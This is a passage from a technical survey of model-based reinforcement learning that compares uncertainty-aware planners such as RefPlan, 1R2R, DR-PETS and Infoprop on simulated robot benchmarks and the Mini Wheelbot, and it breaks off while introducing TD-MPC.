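| All five | 68.7 | 71.5 | 75.5 |

Adding LOOP to a base policy raised its score by 2.9 points on average, and replacing LOOP with RefPlan added another 4.0. RefPlan scored higher than LOOP in 64 of the 75 combinations of policy and dataset, lower in seven and the same in four. The median lead was only 1.6 points, and ten combinations account for over 60% of the total difference. In some of these, LOOP had made the base policy much worse. For example, on Hopper's full-replay dataset, the most varied of its five, COMBO scored 89.9 alone, 54.9 with LOOP and 84.1 with RefPlan.

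LOOP also averages over models, so the 4.0 points do not measure the benefit of averaging. For offline tasks, Sikchi and colleagues score each plan by a penalised average over an ensemble. RefPlan adds a model that depends on the episode's history, a belief that changes, and an average over samples of $m$. The experiments do not include a version of RefPlan with its belief fixed at the starting value, which would have shown what the updating contributes.

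RefPlan also simulates each candidate up to 16 times, so Jeong and colleagues gave LOOP 16 times as many samples in a further test with CQL. Across six datasets, CQL alone averaged 80.6, LOOP 86.5, LOOP with the extra samples 87.5 and RefPlan 90.2. Extra computation therefore explains only a small part of RefPlan's lead over LOOP. But more than half of the remaining gap comes from one Walker2d dataset, on which RefPlan scored 93.6 and LOOP with the extra samples 83.2 ± 8.8. On Hopper, the two planners scored almost the same.

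The most direct evidence on whether marginalising helps comes from varying the number of samples. In tests with CQL on the same six datasets, scores generally rose and the chosen actions varied less as the number of samples increased. Jeong and colleagues caution that the lower variance may not have caused the higher scores. In 16 of the 75 combinations in the main experiments, tuning selected a single sample, so RefPlan planned with one value of $m$, redrawn at every step, instead of averaging over the belief. Its lead over LOOP averaged 1.9 points in these 16 cases and 4.5 in the others. One would expect this difference if marginalising helps, but it is weak evidence because the combinations also differ in many other ways.

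Tuning may have slightly favoured RefPlan, because its grid had 240 settings and LOOP's had 60. If the same scores were used both to choose a setting and to report its performance, the optimizer's curse applies. If all the settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the best of 240 would appear about half a standard deviation better than the best of 60.

RefPlan's model is also unlikely to be simply a more accurate simulator. When Jeong and colleagues used the same history-dependent model to train COMBO policies, the average score on nine datasets fell from 85.9 to 54.7. Planning with the model on top of the original policies raised the average from 85.9 to 93.7. Training lets a policy exploit the model's errors over many updates, while RefPlan takes a few simulated steps from the real state and stays near a policy that already works.

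### Unfamiliar states and smaller datasets

In another test, Jeong and colleagues trained CQL, MAPLE and COMBO on the medium-expert datasets, which contain only fairly competent behaviour, then started each robot in a state taken from the random-action data. The average score of the base policies fell from 94.8 to 65.8. LOOP raised it to 77.8 and RefPlan to 81.4. Both planners therefore recovered much of the loss, and about a quarter of RefPlan's recovery came from what it adds to LOOP. LOOP did better than RefPlan in two of the nine cases, both on Hopper.

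The Reflect-then-Plan paper tested scarce data by cutting each robot's full-replay dataset from a million transitions to 500,000, 250,000, 100,000 and 50,000, with CQL as the base policy. RefPlan outperformed both CQL alone and LOOP on all three robots. The trajectories were removed at random, so even the smaller datasets contained a mixture of good and bad behaviour. The experiment does not cover small datasets collected by a single policy, which would leave larger regions unexplored.

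### When the dynamics change

To test performance under changed dynamics, Jeong and colleagues trained MAPLE on HalfCheetah's full-replay dataset, chosen for its variety. MAPLE already adapts somewhat, because its policy uses a recurrent network to summarise recent experience. At test time, they disabled a joint or replaced the flat ground with a hill, a slope or uneven terrain. The figures are average returns.

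| Change | MAPLE alone | With LOOP | With RefPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled joint | 5,295 | 6,088 | 6,190 |
| Hill | 327 | 950 | 1,224 |
| Gentle slope | 1,087 | 2,363 | 2,435 |
| Steep slope | 2,123 | 3,245 | 6,238 |
| Uneven field | 1,205 | 2,774 | 3,345 |

RefPlan had the highest return on all five tasks. On four of them, LOOP alone achieved 69% to 95% of RefPlan's improvement over MAPLE, so most of the benefit there came from planning itself, even though LOOP's model described the unchanged robot on flat ground. On the fifth, the steep slope, RefPlan nearly doubled LOOP's return. Jeong and colleagues give no spread for these figures, so it is hard to judge how reliable this one large difference is. They lowered the terrain to make the tasks easier, but they note that RefPlan's performance still dropped considerably, especially on the hill and the gentle slope.

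### What the encoder could have learned to recognise

An encoder can learn to recognise a change only if its training data contain examples of it. VariBAD meets this condition by training on many environments with different dynamics or rewards, and Zintgraf and colleagues say the method assumes only access to a distribution of such environments. RefPlan's encoder, however, is trained on data from a single robot with unchanging dynamics.

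The changed HalfCheetah tasks come from *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018). There, the agent trained with a randomly chosen joint disabled in each rollout, and was then tested with a disabled joint that had always worked during training. For the slope tasks, it trained on random gentle slopes. The agent could therefore learn how a disabled joint or a slope shows up in recent experience. In RefPlan's data, every joint works and the ground is always flat, so nothing in training would lead any value of $m$ to represent a disabled joint or a slope.

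Even data from several environments may not be enough for an agent to learn to tell them apart. Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2020), in *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration*, showed that an encoder can learn to distinguish two environments if the data from both include some state and action where they differ. Environments that differ in the wind pushing a robot at every step easily meet this condition, but rooms that differ only in where the exit is may not. If each training robot visits only its own exit, the data fit one room with many exits just as well as many rooms with one exit each. Their agent did poorly on tasks of this kind until they collected data in each environment with policies trained in the others. This solution requires new data, so it can't be used when only an existing dataset is available.

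RefPlan's encoder may also have learned to recognize styles of movement. D4RL's mixed datasets contain several, from stumbling to fast running, and recent history shows which one the robot is in. Encoding the style in $m$ could help a network of limited size make better predictions for it. This would explain why RefPlan does better than LOOP on an unchanged robot, where there is no change in the dynamics to detect. After a real change, the unfamiliar history will probably move the belief, but the encoder has not been trained to move it in the right direction, or even to become less certain. The encoder also may not detect the change at all.

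The remaining uncertainty also concerns regions the dataset does not cover. Many different environments can behave identically on one offline dataset. RefPlan's encoder has no examples of these alternatives, although the members of the decoder's ensemble may differ in the uncovered regions. NEUBAY, the method in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, simulates the missing variety by training a history-dependent policy on many plausible world models. Jeong and colleagues suggest augmenting the data, while *JEPA-TTT* (2026) continues to train the world model during deployment.

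## DR-PETS and 1R2R: planning for the worse models instead of the average

A planner that maximises an average, as PETS does, accepts a chance of disaster if the other outcomes are good enough. It treats a 5% chance that the true dynamics will wreck the robot like a 5% chance that a gust of wind will, but the two risks differ when many robots follow the same plan. If gusts wreck 5% of runs, the owner of 1,000 robots loses about 50. If the 5% comes from uncertainty about the dynamics, every robot faces the same true model, so the owner loses either none of them or all of them. The expected loss is the same, but an owner who can't risk losing the whole fleet needs a rule that gives bad outcomes more weight.

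1R2R supplies such a rule by raising the probability of the worse outcomes that the ensemble predicts, while DR-PETS does so by shifting the predicted outcomes themselves in a harmful direction.

### Conditional value at risk

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average of the worst $\alpha$ share of outcomes. At $\alpha=1$ it is the ordinary average, and it approaches the worst case as $\alpha$ goes to zero. An equivalent definition uses weights $\xi$ on the outcomes of a return $Z$:

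$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}[\xi Z]\qquad\text{with } 0\le\xi\le\tfrac1\alpha \text{ and } \mathbb{E}[\xi]=1$$

The weights can multiply the probability of a bad outcome by at most $1/\alpha$, so an outcome with zero probability still has zero probability after reweighting.

In the earlier example with five models, plan C returns 9 under four models and 0 under the fifth. The worst 40% of its outcomes are half 0s and half 9s, so its CVaR at that level is 4.5, which is below the 6 that plan A always returns. CVaR ranks A above C whenever $\alpha$ is below 0.6. Unlike the standard-deviation penalty, CVaR never scores plan D below A, because D returns either 6 or 20.

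### Training on the worse next states

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, used CVaR to train policies from a fixed dataset. Their method, 1R2R, uses an ensemble of five networks that each predict a Gaussian, and a value function $V$ that it learns along with the policy. It repeats these steps:

1. Start from a state in the dataset and choose an action with the current policy.
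2. Draw ten candidate next states from the ensemble.
3. Rank the candidates by $V$ and pick the next state at random from the lowest $\alpha$ share. With $\alpha=0.7$, each of the seven worst has probability 1/7 and the best three have none.
4. Add the transition to a synthetic dataset, and continue until the rollout is one or five steps long.
5. Update the policy and the value function on equal parts of real and synthetic data.

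1R2R needs no separate uncertainty penalty. Where the ensemble members disagree, the candidates are spread out, so dropping the best ones lowers the predicted value more. Noise has the same effect. If the members' means have standard deviation $\sigma_E$, the noise has standard deviation $\sigma_A$, and the value changes linearly with the next state at slope $K$, the result is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=V(\mu_0)-c_\alpha|K|\sqrt{\sigma_E^2+\sigma_A^2}$$

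where $\mu_0$ is the average prediction and $c_\alpha$ depends only on $\alpha$ (0.80 at $\alpha=0.5$). With a slope of 1 and standard deviations of 3 and 4, the value falls by 4. The formula makes no distinction between lack of data and noise. Rigter and colleagues intended this, since a policy should avoid a bad outcome whatever its source. They note that separate settings might be better if the estimate of either uncertainty is poor.

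Because the reweighting applies at every step, even mild caution accumulates. At $\alpha=0.9$, $c_\alpha$ is 0.195, so over 100 independent steps of equal variance the value falls by 19.5 times one step's standard deviation. The standard deviation of the sum is only 10 times one step's, so this is as pessimistic as averaging the worst 6% or 7% of whole trajectories. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead applies CVaR to whole trajectories by steering a generative model towards those with low returns.

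### What 1R2R gained and lost

On 12 deterministic D4RL datasets, 1R2R outperformed most earlier methods and was competitive with the best. Without the reweighting, training diverged on several datasets, and the score on Hopper's medium-replay dataset fell from 92.9 to 55.3. Because these environments are deterministic, the gain must come from keeping the policy away from model errors. A little caution was usually enough, since the mildest of the three settings that Rigter and colleagues tried, $\alpha=0.9$, was best on nine of the 12 datasets. They chose the setting by testing policies in the real environment, which someone with only a fixed dataset could not do, though they tuned most of the competing methods in the same way.

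Two further tasks had random dynamics. In one, the agent had to convert 100 units of a currency before a deadline while the exchange rate fluctuated. In the other, it set the doses of two HIV drugs whose effectiveness varied. In both tasks, the aim was a high average return over the worst 10% of episodes.

| Version | Currency, worst 10% | Currency, all | HIV, worst 10% | HIV, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
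| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| Without reweighting | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| With a single model | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |

On the currency task, cautious reweighting doubled the result in bad episodes but reduced the average by about a fifth. The single-model version did almost as well, so nearly all of this protection was against the fluctuating exchange rate rather than model error. On the HIV task, reweighting also raised the average, partly because training without it was unstable in some runs.

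The last test added random wind to Hopper and Walker2d. The table shows scores for the worst 10% of episodes, averaged over both robots and two wind strengths. CODAC is an earlier risk-averse method that learns a distribution of returns without a dynamics model, and CQL does not account for risk.

| Datasets | 1R2R | CODAC | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 31.2 | 32.4 | 36.8 |
| Medium-replay | 42.9 | 34.4 | 31.5 |
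| Medium-expert | 36.6 | 36.5 | 58.9 |

1R2R was clearly ahead only on the medium-replay data, which are the most varied. On the medium-expert data it was far behind CQL, even though CQL doesn't consider risk. Rigter and colleagues point to earlier findings that model-based methods do less well on datasets that mix distinct behaviours. Weighting the predictions carefully can't make up for a poor model. A larger ensemble didn't help either. With 15 networks instead of five, the average score for the worst episodes on the six Walker2d datasets fell from 28.5 to 23.6.

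### Wasserstein sets and the DR-PETS objective

CVaR can only choose among outcomes that the ensemble predicts. *DR-PETS* (2025) extends PETS to cover outcomes near them as well. It needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and uses the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In its order-two form, the distance is

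$$W(P,Q)=\min_{\pi}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\|x-y\|^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing the outcomes of $P$ with those of $Q$. Shifting every outcome by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1, and so does shifting 4% of the probability by 0.5.

Let $\hat P_a$ be the distribution of states that the five-network ensemble predicts for plan $a$. The Wasserstein set with radius $\varepsilon$ contains every distribution $Q$ within that distance of $\hat P_a$, and the planner solves

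$$\max_a\;\min_{Q:\,W(Q,\hat P_a)\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim Q}\big[R(s,a)\big]$$

The inner minimum is over infinitely many distributions. For a small radius, a duality result turns it into a penalty on the gradient of the reward. In the order-two case the problem becomes

$$\max_a\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat P_a}\big[R(s,a)\big]-\varepsilon\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat P_a}\|\nabla_s R(s,a)\|^2\Big)^{1/2}\Big\}$$

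The penalty is large where a small error in the predicted state would change the reward a lot. DR-PETS adds it to the score that PETS uses in model predictive control, so unlike an earlier robust method, it does not need to corrupt the training data with simulated attacks.

For a reward of $-x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from a target, the approximation becomes less accurate as the radius grows. If the predicted root-mean-square distance is 0.5, the average reward is −0.25. With a radius of 0.1, the approximate worst case is −0.35 and the exact one is −0.36. With a radius of 1, the approximate worst case is −1.25 and the exact one is −2.25, so the approximation misses half of the possible drop in reward from the average.

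The approximation fails more seriously at a cliff. Suppose all 20 of a plan's particles stop short of the edge, the nearest by half a metre. With a radius of 0.1, the set includes distributions that put 4% of the probability over the edge, so the exact objective accounts for a fall. But if the reward is flat up to the edge, its gradient is zero at every particle and the penalty vanishes. *Learn-To-Propagate* (2026), a motion planner that also uses Wasserstein sets, avoids this problem by calculating the probability directly. It sorts the predicted points by their distance from a region and moves the nearest ones in first, until it has used up the radius.

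### Tests against ordinary PETS

On adversarial versions of two small tasks, the pendulum and the cart-pole, *DR-PETS* reports that the new planner was more robust than ordinary PETS.

But balancing tasks like these may be a weak test of the penalty. With a reward of $-x^2$, the plan with the smallest average squared distance also has the smallest penalty, so the same plan is best under both the robust and the ordinary objective. The penalty can change the choice only through other parts of the reward, such as a term that discourages motor effort. A task with a narrow safe route beside a steep but smooth drop in reward would test the method better.

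### The price of caution

A simpler way to be cautious is to penalise uncertain predictions directly. Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, changed the score that PETS gives an action sequence to

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,\omega$$

Here $\omega$ is the variance of the particles' predicted states, averaged over the horizon and the state dimensions. The variance at each step is divided by the typical variance at that step, because later predictions always vary more.

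They trained four networks on random cart-pole data, after removing every transition in which the pole leaned more than 6° to one side. The models were not updated during the tests. With the penalty, the pole spent less time leaning to the unfamiliar side, although the reward had no term for avoiding that side. The agent also collected less reward. Its results varied less between runs, but there were only three runs per setting.

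A cart-pole behaves the same way on both sides, so the agent gave up reward to avoid a side that was missing from the data but no more dangerous than the other. The penalty causes this because it measures disagreement about the state, even when that disagreement doesn't affect the reward. 1R2R ranks next states by value, so it doesn't penalize disagreement that leaves the value unchanged.

If an agent is still learning, avoiding unfamiliar states keeps it from learning about them. Radic Webster and Flach acknowledge that the agent has to explore to improve, and suggest setting $\beta$ according to the acceptable risk. A review, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), warns that too much pessimism can make a system refuse harmless actions and prevent it from collecting the evidence that would reduce its uncertainty. In autonomous driving experiments, *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making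 and Control Framework* (2026) found that the car treated normal situations as hazardous and froze when the CVaR level was too low, and broke safety rules more often when it had no risk aversion. That system used an ensemble of value functions, not of dynamics models, but the trade-off is the same.

One option is to use different rules for acting and for learning. The planner in *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) scores each action sequence by the most optimistic ensemble member when it acts, which leads it to explore. When it trains its value function, it uses the median member. Like posterior sampling, this approach suits only a system that can survive its mistakes.

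Changing the decision rule may also be unnecessary if the score already penalises disasters fully. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) tested planners that sample eight possible futures for each plan on nine tasks, most of which included an irreversible failure such as falling through ice. Averaging over the futures succeeded in 60.0% of episodes and CVaR in 58.1%. On four of the tasks, plain averaging succeeded in 61.9% of episodes when the score was based on distance to the goal, and in 88.9% when the score accounted for the fact that a fallen agent can never arrive. The sampled futures represent randomness in the environment, not uncertainty about the model, but the results still suggest that designers should check how heavily the score penalises failure before adding risk aversion.

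### Errors outside the set

Taking the worst case over an ensemble protects only against errors that some member represents. A pendulum with 50% more mass accelerates a third less under the same motor torque. If all five networks learned from the lighter pendulum, they all predict the same wrong acceleration, and neither CVaR nor a variance penalty detects the error. A Wasserstein set can include the heavier pendulum, but only if the radius is at least as large as the resulting error in the predicted state. A constant radius also allows for as much error in states the agent has visited often as in states it has never visited.

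Another remedy is to include models with the feared errors in the ensemble. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) uses a set of simulators with different physical parameters. It multiplies the weight of simulator $k$ by $\exp(-\beta H_k)$, where $H_k$ is the average value of the states it predicts, and limits how far the weights can move from their initial values. In the five-model example, applying this weighting to plan C's returns with $\beta=0.1$ raises the bad model's weight from 20% to 38% and lowers the plan's score from 7.2 to 5.6, just below plan A's. This approach works for errors the designer can anticipate and simulate, such as a heavier load.

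*DR-PETS* describes its planner as certifying robustness against adversarial perturbations. The mathematics provides an approximate lower bound on the expected reward for any distribution in the set the planner considers, valid when the set's radius is small. It does not establish that the real system is in that set. The bound also covers only average reward, and the objective has no safety constraints, so individual crashes are not ruled out.

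The radius is usually chosen rather than calculated. According to *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026), all known sampling-based planners with Wasserstein sets had treated it as a tuning parameter, without calculating a size that guarantees that the set contains the true distribution. *Learn-To-Propagate* calculates such a size from independent samples and states the probability that the guarantee holds. The samples have to come from the distribution the robot will face, so a guarantee based on samples collected before a motor wore out does not cover the worn motor.

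## Infoprop: removing model uncertainty from simulated trajectories

PILCO and the TS1 variant of PETS average over the possible dynamics models again at every simulated step. This adds uncertainty about the dynamics to the trajectory as if it were randomness in the environment. In *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) argue that simulated trajectories should contain only the environment's own randomness. Their method, Infoprop, removes the ensemble's disagreement from each predicted state and uses that disagreement to decide when to stop the simulation.

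The agent uses Infoprop to generate training data rather than to plan at every step. It runs its current policy in the learned model, stores the simulated transitions, and trains the policy on them with a model-free algorithm, as MBPO does. Errors in the simulated data therefore harm the policy during training, because it learns to respond to events that would not happen.

### How disagreement becomes noise

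The clearest illustration is a one-dimensional random walk in which the environment adds a random action and a small Gaussian disturbance, with standard deviation 0.01, to the state at each step. Frauenknecht and colleagues generated 1,000 walks of 100 steps and trained five small networks on them. They then used the networks to simulate another 1,000 walks, drawing a random network at every step as in TS1. These walks spread much further than the real ones, while Infoprop walks from the same networks spread only slightly further.

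If the networks' mean predictions differ with a standard deviation of 0.03, TS1 adds a variance of 0.0009 to the environment's 0.0001 at every step. Leaving aside the random actions, the standard deviation after 100 steps is 0.32 instead of 0.10.

In the earlier drift example, the trajectories had to cover everywhere the agent might end up, given what it knows. TS1 made them too narrow for that purpose, whereas TS∞ suits it. Infoprop's trajectories are supposed to resemble real ones, so they should contain no model error, and by that standard TS1 makes them too wide.

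Before Infoprop, *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning by Integrating Dropout Uncertainty* (2023) warned that merging aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty could make the variance too large over several steps. It proposed filtering out the effect of the aleatoric part, rather than the epistemic part as Infoprop does.

But the extra noise may also be useful. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018), the ME-TRPO paper, compared six ways of simulating trajectories, five of which used the whole ensemble. Drawing a random member at every step was the most robust across environments, ahead of following the mean prediction or keeping one member for the whole episode. According to the paper, random switching keeps the policy from overfitting to the learned models. A policy can't easily exploit one network's error if the next step probably comes from a different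 network. Infoprop gives up this protection and relies on its stopping rules instead.

### Combining the networks' predictions

At each simulated step, network $e$ predicts the next state as a Gaussian with mean $\mu_e$ and covariance $\Sigma_e$. Infoprop treats the $E$ networks as noisy sensors that all measure the same thing, and fuses their predictions into one Gaussian:

$$\bar\Sigma=\Big(\frac1E\sum_e\Sigma_e^{-1}\Big)^{-1},\qquad \bar\mu=\bar\Sigma\,\frac1E\sum_e\Sigma_e^{-1}\mu_e$$

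Networks that predict less noise get more weight. This formula, called covariance intersection, does not require knowing how strongly the networks' errors are correlated. Five identical predictions with variance 1 give a fused variance of 1, whereas treating them as independent measurements would give 0.2. The larger figure is appropriate because the variance represents randomness in the environment, which training more networks does not reduce.

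Infoprop then measures how much the networks disagree about the mean:

$$\Sigma^{\Delta}=\frac1E\sum_e(\mu_e-\bar\mu)(\mu_e-\bar\mu)^\top$$

Next, it draws a state $\hat s$ from one randomly chosen network, as TS1 would, and infers which environment state this draw corresponds to. The answer is a Gaussian with mean $\tilde\mu$ and covariance $\tilde\Sigma$:

$$\tilde\mu=\bar\mu+K(\hat s-\bar\mu),\qquad \tilde\Sigma=(I-K)\bar\Sigma,\qquad K=\bar\Sigma\,(\bar\Sigma+\Sigma^{\Delta})^{-1}$$

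Infoprop draws the next state in the rollout from this Gaussian. The matrix $K$ gives the share of the deviation $\hat s-\bar\mu$ that Infoprop attributes to the environment's noise. Infoprop discards the rest as model error.

In the earlier example, two networks predict means of 1 and 3, each with variance 0.5. The fused mean is 2, the fused variance is 0.5 and the disagreement is 1, so TS1 draws states with a total variance of 1.5. Here $K=0.5/1.5=1/3$. If the draw is 3.5, which is 1.5 above the fused mean, Infoprop keeps a third of that deviation. The inferred state has mean 2.5 and variance 1/3. Over all possible draws, the variance of the next state is $(1/3)^2\times1.5+1/3=0.5$, so the disagreement no longer contributes to it.

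Drawing directly from the fused Gaussian would give the same distribution. The extra step is used to obtain $\tilde\Sigma$, which describes the remaining uncertainty about the environment state once the model's draw is known. If the networks agree perfectly, $\tilde\Sigma$ is zero.

The fusion is sensitive to overconfidence. If the first network in the example predicted a variance of 0.01 instead of 0.5, it would determine almost the whole prediction, moving the fused mean from 2 to 1.04 and reducing the fused variance to 0.02. Infoprop therefore assumes that the networks do not underestimate the environment's noise in the region where it uses them.

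### When to stop

Infoprop measures the information lost at each step as the entropy of the inferred state. In one dimension this is

$$\mathbb H=\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e\,\tilde\sigma^2)-\log_2 \delta$$

bits, where $\tilde\sigma^2$ is the variance of the inferred state and $\delta$ is the precision to which the state is rounded. With $\delta=0.01$, the step in the example loses 7.9 bits. If the networks had predicted 1.9 and 2.1, it would lose 5.4 bits.

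A rollout ends when a single step loses too much information or when the total loss over the rollout becomes too large. After each retraining, Infoprop calculates the information loss for every real transition recorded so far. The single-step limit is the 99th percentile of these losses. The limit on the total is 100 times the first percentile, so a rollout can last 100 steps if every step is about as reliable as the best 1% of the real data. Each dimension of the state has its own limits, and exceeding any one of them ends the rollout.

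The choice of rounding affects how strict the total limit is. If the best steps lose 5.4 bits and every step in a rollout loses 7.9, the rollout lasts 67 steps. Rounding to 0.0001 adds 6.6 bits to every step's loss, and the same rollout then lasts 82 steps.

The limit on accumulated uncertainty is the main change from MACURA, its predecessor from *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024). MACURA checks only single-step uncertainty, so errors can accumulate over many moderately uncertain steps that each pass the check. Its original experiments capped rollouts at ten steps.

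But the information loss has a ceiling. In one dimension, $\tilde\sigma^2$ can never exceed the fused noise variance, however much the networks disagree. If the two networks in the example predicted −8 and 12 instead of 1 and 3, the disagreement would rise from 1 to 100, but the loss would rise only from 7.9 to 8.2 bits. The loss therefore shows whether the disagreement is large compared with the noise, but barely increases as a large disagreement grows. If the limit is above this ceiling, the rollout continues from a state near 2, even though both networks assign that state an extremely low probability.

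### The assumption that the networks are right on average

Infoprop also assumes that the ensemble is unbiased in the trusted region, meaning that the networks' errors cancel out in the mean prediction. Frauenknecht and colleagues consider this reasonable because the Infoprop walks showed no substantial bias. But an error that all the networks share causes no disagreement, so Infoprop measures no information loss from it. Its limits can't detect the error either, because Infoprop calculates them from the same networks' uncertainty.

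*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) checked the trusted region on a simulated cart-pole. It tested five successive models from one training run, using 32 actions in each state on two grids of 81 by 81 states. Every tested state and action inside the trusted region had a one-step error below 0.01. The region where the model was accurate was considerably larger than the trusted region, so the single-step limit was cautious. These results support the assumption for a system with four state dimensions and unchanging dynamics, but they do not rule out small errors that all point the same way and add up over 100 steps.

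The assumption looks less safe for models that predict a latent state from images. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied a common type of latent model on four simulated tasks. When rollouts started from unfamiliar states, the networks' disagreement was high at first but quickly fell to normal levels, because the rollouts moved back towards familiar latent states, where the networks agree. Meanwhile, the predicted body positions drifted further from the true ones. A stopping rule based on disagreement could treat such a rollout as reliable.

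Long rollouts may also need more networks. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* uses an ensemble of 100 for long rollouts in offline benchmarks, on the grounds that five are too few.

### Results on simulated robots

Frauenknecht and colleagues put Infoprop into MBPO's training scheme and called the result Infoprop-Dyna. They compared it with MBPO, MACURA and SAC on half-cheetah, Walker, Hopper and Ant, with five random seeds each. Infoprop-Dyna matched or outperformed MACURA. It learned faster than MBPO and reached higher final returns than MBPO did. It also outperformed SAC while using a fraction of SAC's real interaction. Its rollouts were much longer than those of MBPO and MACURA on every task except Ant.

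When all three methods could simulate up to 100 steps on Hopper, the trajectories from MBPO and MACURA became widely scattered, while those from Infoprop stayed consistent with the real data. Infoprop's advantage over MACURA was therefore clearer in the quality of the simulated data than in the returns. The comparison with MACURA is fairer than the one with MBPO, because Infoprop and MACURA both explore with correlated noise and adapt the length of their rollouts.

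More accurate data did not always improve learning. On Hopper, Frauenknecht and colleagues lowered the single-step limit from the 99th percentile, the standard setting, to the 97th. This gave the most accurate data, but returns were unstable throughout training. Raising the limit to the 99.99th percentile made learning more stable than it was at the 99th. With layer normalisation, a common way to stabilise neural networks, training was stable even at the 97th.

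Infoprop-Dyna was also unstable on Humanoid, a more complex walking task, although the simulated data still matched the real data. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the networks estimating long-term value overfit and then lose their ability to learn. This explanation fits the ME-TRPO result, because noisier simulated data may have kept these networks from overfitting.

Infoprop does not make a policy cautious either. Eisele and colleagues tested Infoprop-Dyna on cart-pole and Walker tasks, where it earned higher returns than the methods designed for safety but had no mechanism for avoiding failures. They added a filter that changes actions likely to cause a failure or leave the model's trusted region. This reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold, but on Walker the filter required initial data from four million interactions.

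### The Mini Wheelbot test

The Mini Wheelbot is a small robot that has to balance while driving like a unicycle. *The Mini Wheelbot* (2025) notes that classic linear control methods cannot control its turning. In *Learning to Race in Minutes* (2026), Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe used Infoprop-Dyna to teach the robot to race around a fixed track without a physics simulator.

A person first drove the robot for one minute with a joystick and an approximate MPC controller. The robot then collected data with its own policy, and a computing cluster retrained the dynamics model and the policy on this data. The robot completed its first lap after six minutes of real experience and reached its best performance after 11.

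| | MPC with joystick | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 0.15 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| Top speed | 0.33 m/s | 0.97 m/s |

The learned policy took fast corners in a controlled slide, which is hard to reproduce in a physics simulator. The MPC controller instead used gyroscopic effects to turn the robot.

In their 2026 overview, Frauenknecht and colleagues say this substantially outperformed a nonlinear MPC baseline. But Subhasish and colleagues say nobody had previously designed a controller for this racing task. The baseline was a general driving controller under human guidance, so the result does not show that the learned policy would beat an MPC controller built for racing.

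The test shows that the whole system can learn a fast, unstable task on real hardware from very little data. We can't tell how much Infoprop's handling of uncertainty contributed, because Subhasish and colleagues describe a single training run and did not repeat it with TS1, shorter rollouts or a single network. The result also depended on the initial driving data, large-scale simulation on the cluster, and a model that took in a short history of states and actions.

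### Stopping rollouts while the model is still learning

Disagreement can also determine how long rollouts last while the dynamics model is training. Many world models learn by predicting a fixed number of steps ahead, using each prediction as input for the next. Early in training, the later predictions are mostly accumulated error, so computing them wastes computation. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested a rule that ends these rollouts when the model becomes too uncertain.

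The ensemble had five output heads on one shared recurrent network, which takes less computation than five separate models but makes the heads more likely to share errors. After a warm-up phase, each rollout ran for between four and 32 steps. Within that range, it stopped once the heads disagreed more than they typically had at the second step of rollouts at the end of the warm-up.

The main test used about six million simulated transitions from the four-legged robot ANYmal-D. The table gives normalised prediction errors, averaged over three runs. The last two rows give computation as the number of rollout steps needed to match the accuracy of the version that always used 32.

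| Length of training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Rollout steps computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| Always 8 after warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Set by disagreement | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

Stopping rollouts based on disagreement cut computation by 72% compared with always using 32 steps. Fixed eight-step rollouts gave the lowest error over 32 steps but the highest over 160. On Ant, learning was again faster with the adaptive rule than with fixed 32-step rollouts.

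Zymla and colleagues also tried dropout, which switches off random units in one network and uses the spread over ten passes to measure uncertainty. At dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.4, the rollouts stayed at the minimum of four steps. They grew longer during training only at a rate of 0.8, and that version was less accurate than the ensemble for the same amount of computation. The ensemble was therefore the better choice here, mainly because it did not require finding a suitable dropout rate.

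Another experiment replayed the same sequence of rollout lengths without checking uncertainty. The resulting model was just as accurate, so the benefit came from starting with short rollouts and lengthening them over time. Disagreement was useful because it produced this schedule automatically. When Zymla and colleagues then trained policies in simulation, they found no clear difference between policies that used the adaptive model and those that used the fixed-length one.

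## EfficientTDMPC: averaging over dynamics models in a learned latent space

Most of the ensembles described so far predict physical quantities such as joint angles and speeds. The TD-MPC family of agents ("temporal difference learning for model predictive control") instead plans in a learned latent space and uses a value network to estimate returns beyond the first few steps. EfficientTDMPC, from 2026, adds an ensemble of dynamics models to this design. These models are trained together with the networks that score their predictions, so they are much less independent than the models in PETS.

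### How TD-MPC plans

Hansen, Wang and Su (2022), in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, introduced an agent with five parts:

- An encoder turns the observation $s_t$ into a latent state $z_t=h(s_t)$.
- A dynamics model predicts the next latent state, $z_{t+1}=f(z_t,a_t)$.
- A reward network $R(z,a)$ predicts the reward of each step.
- A value network estimates the return after the horizon.
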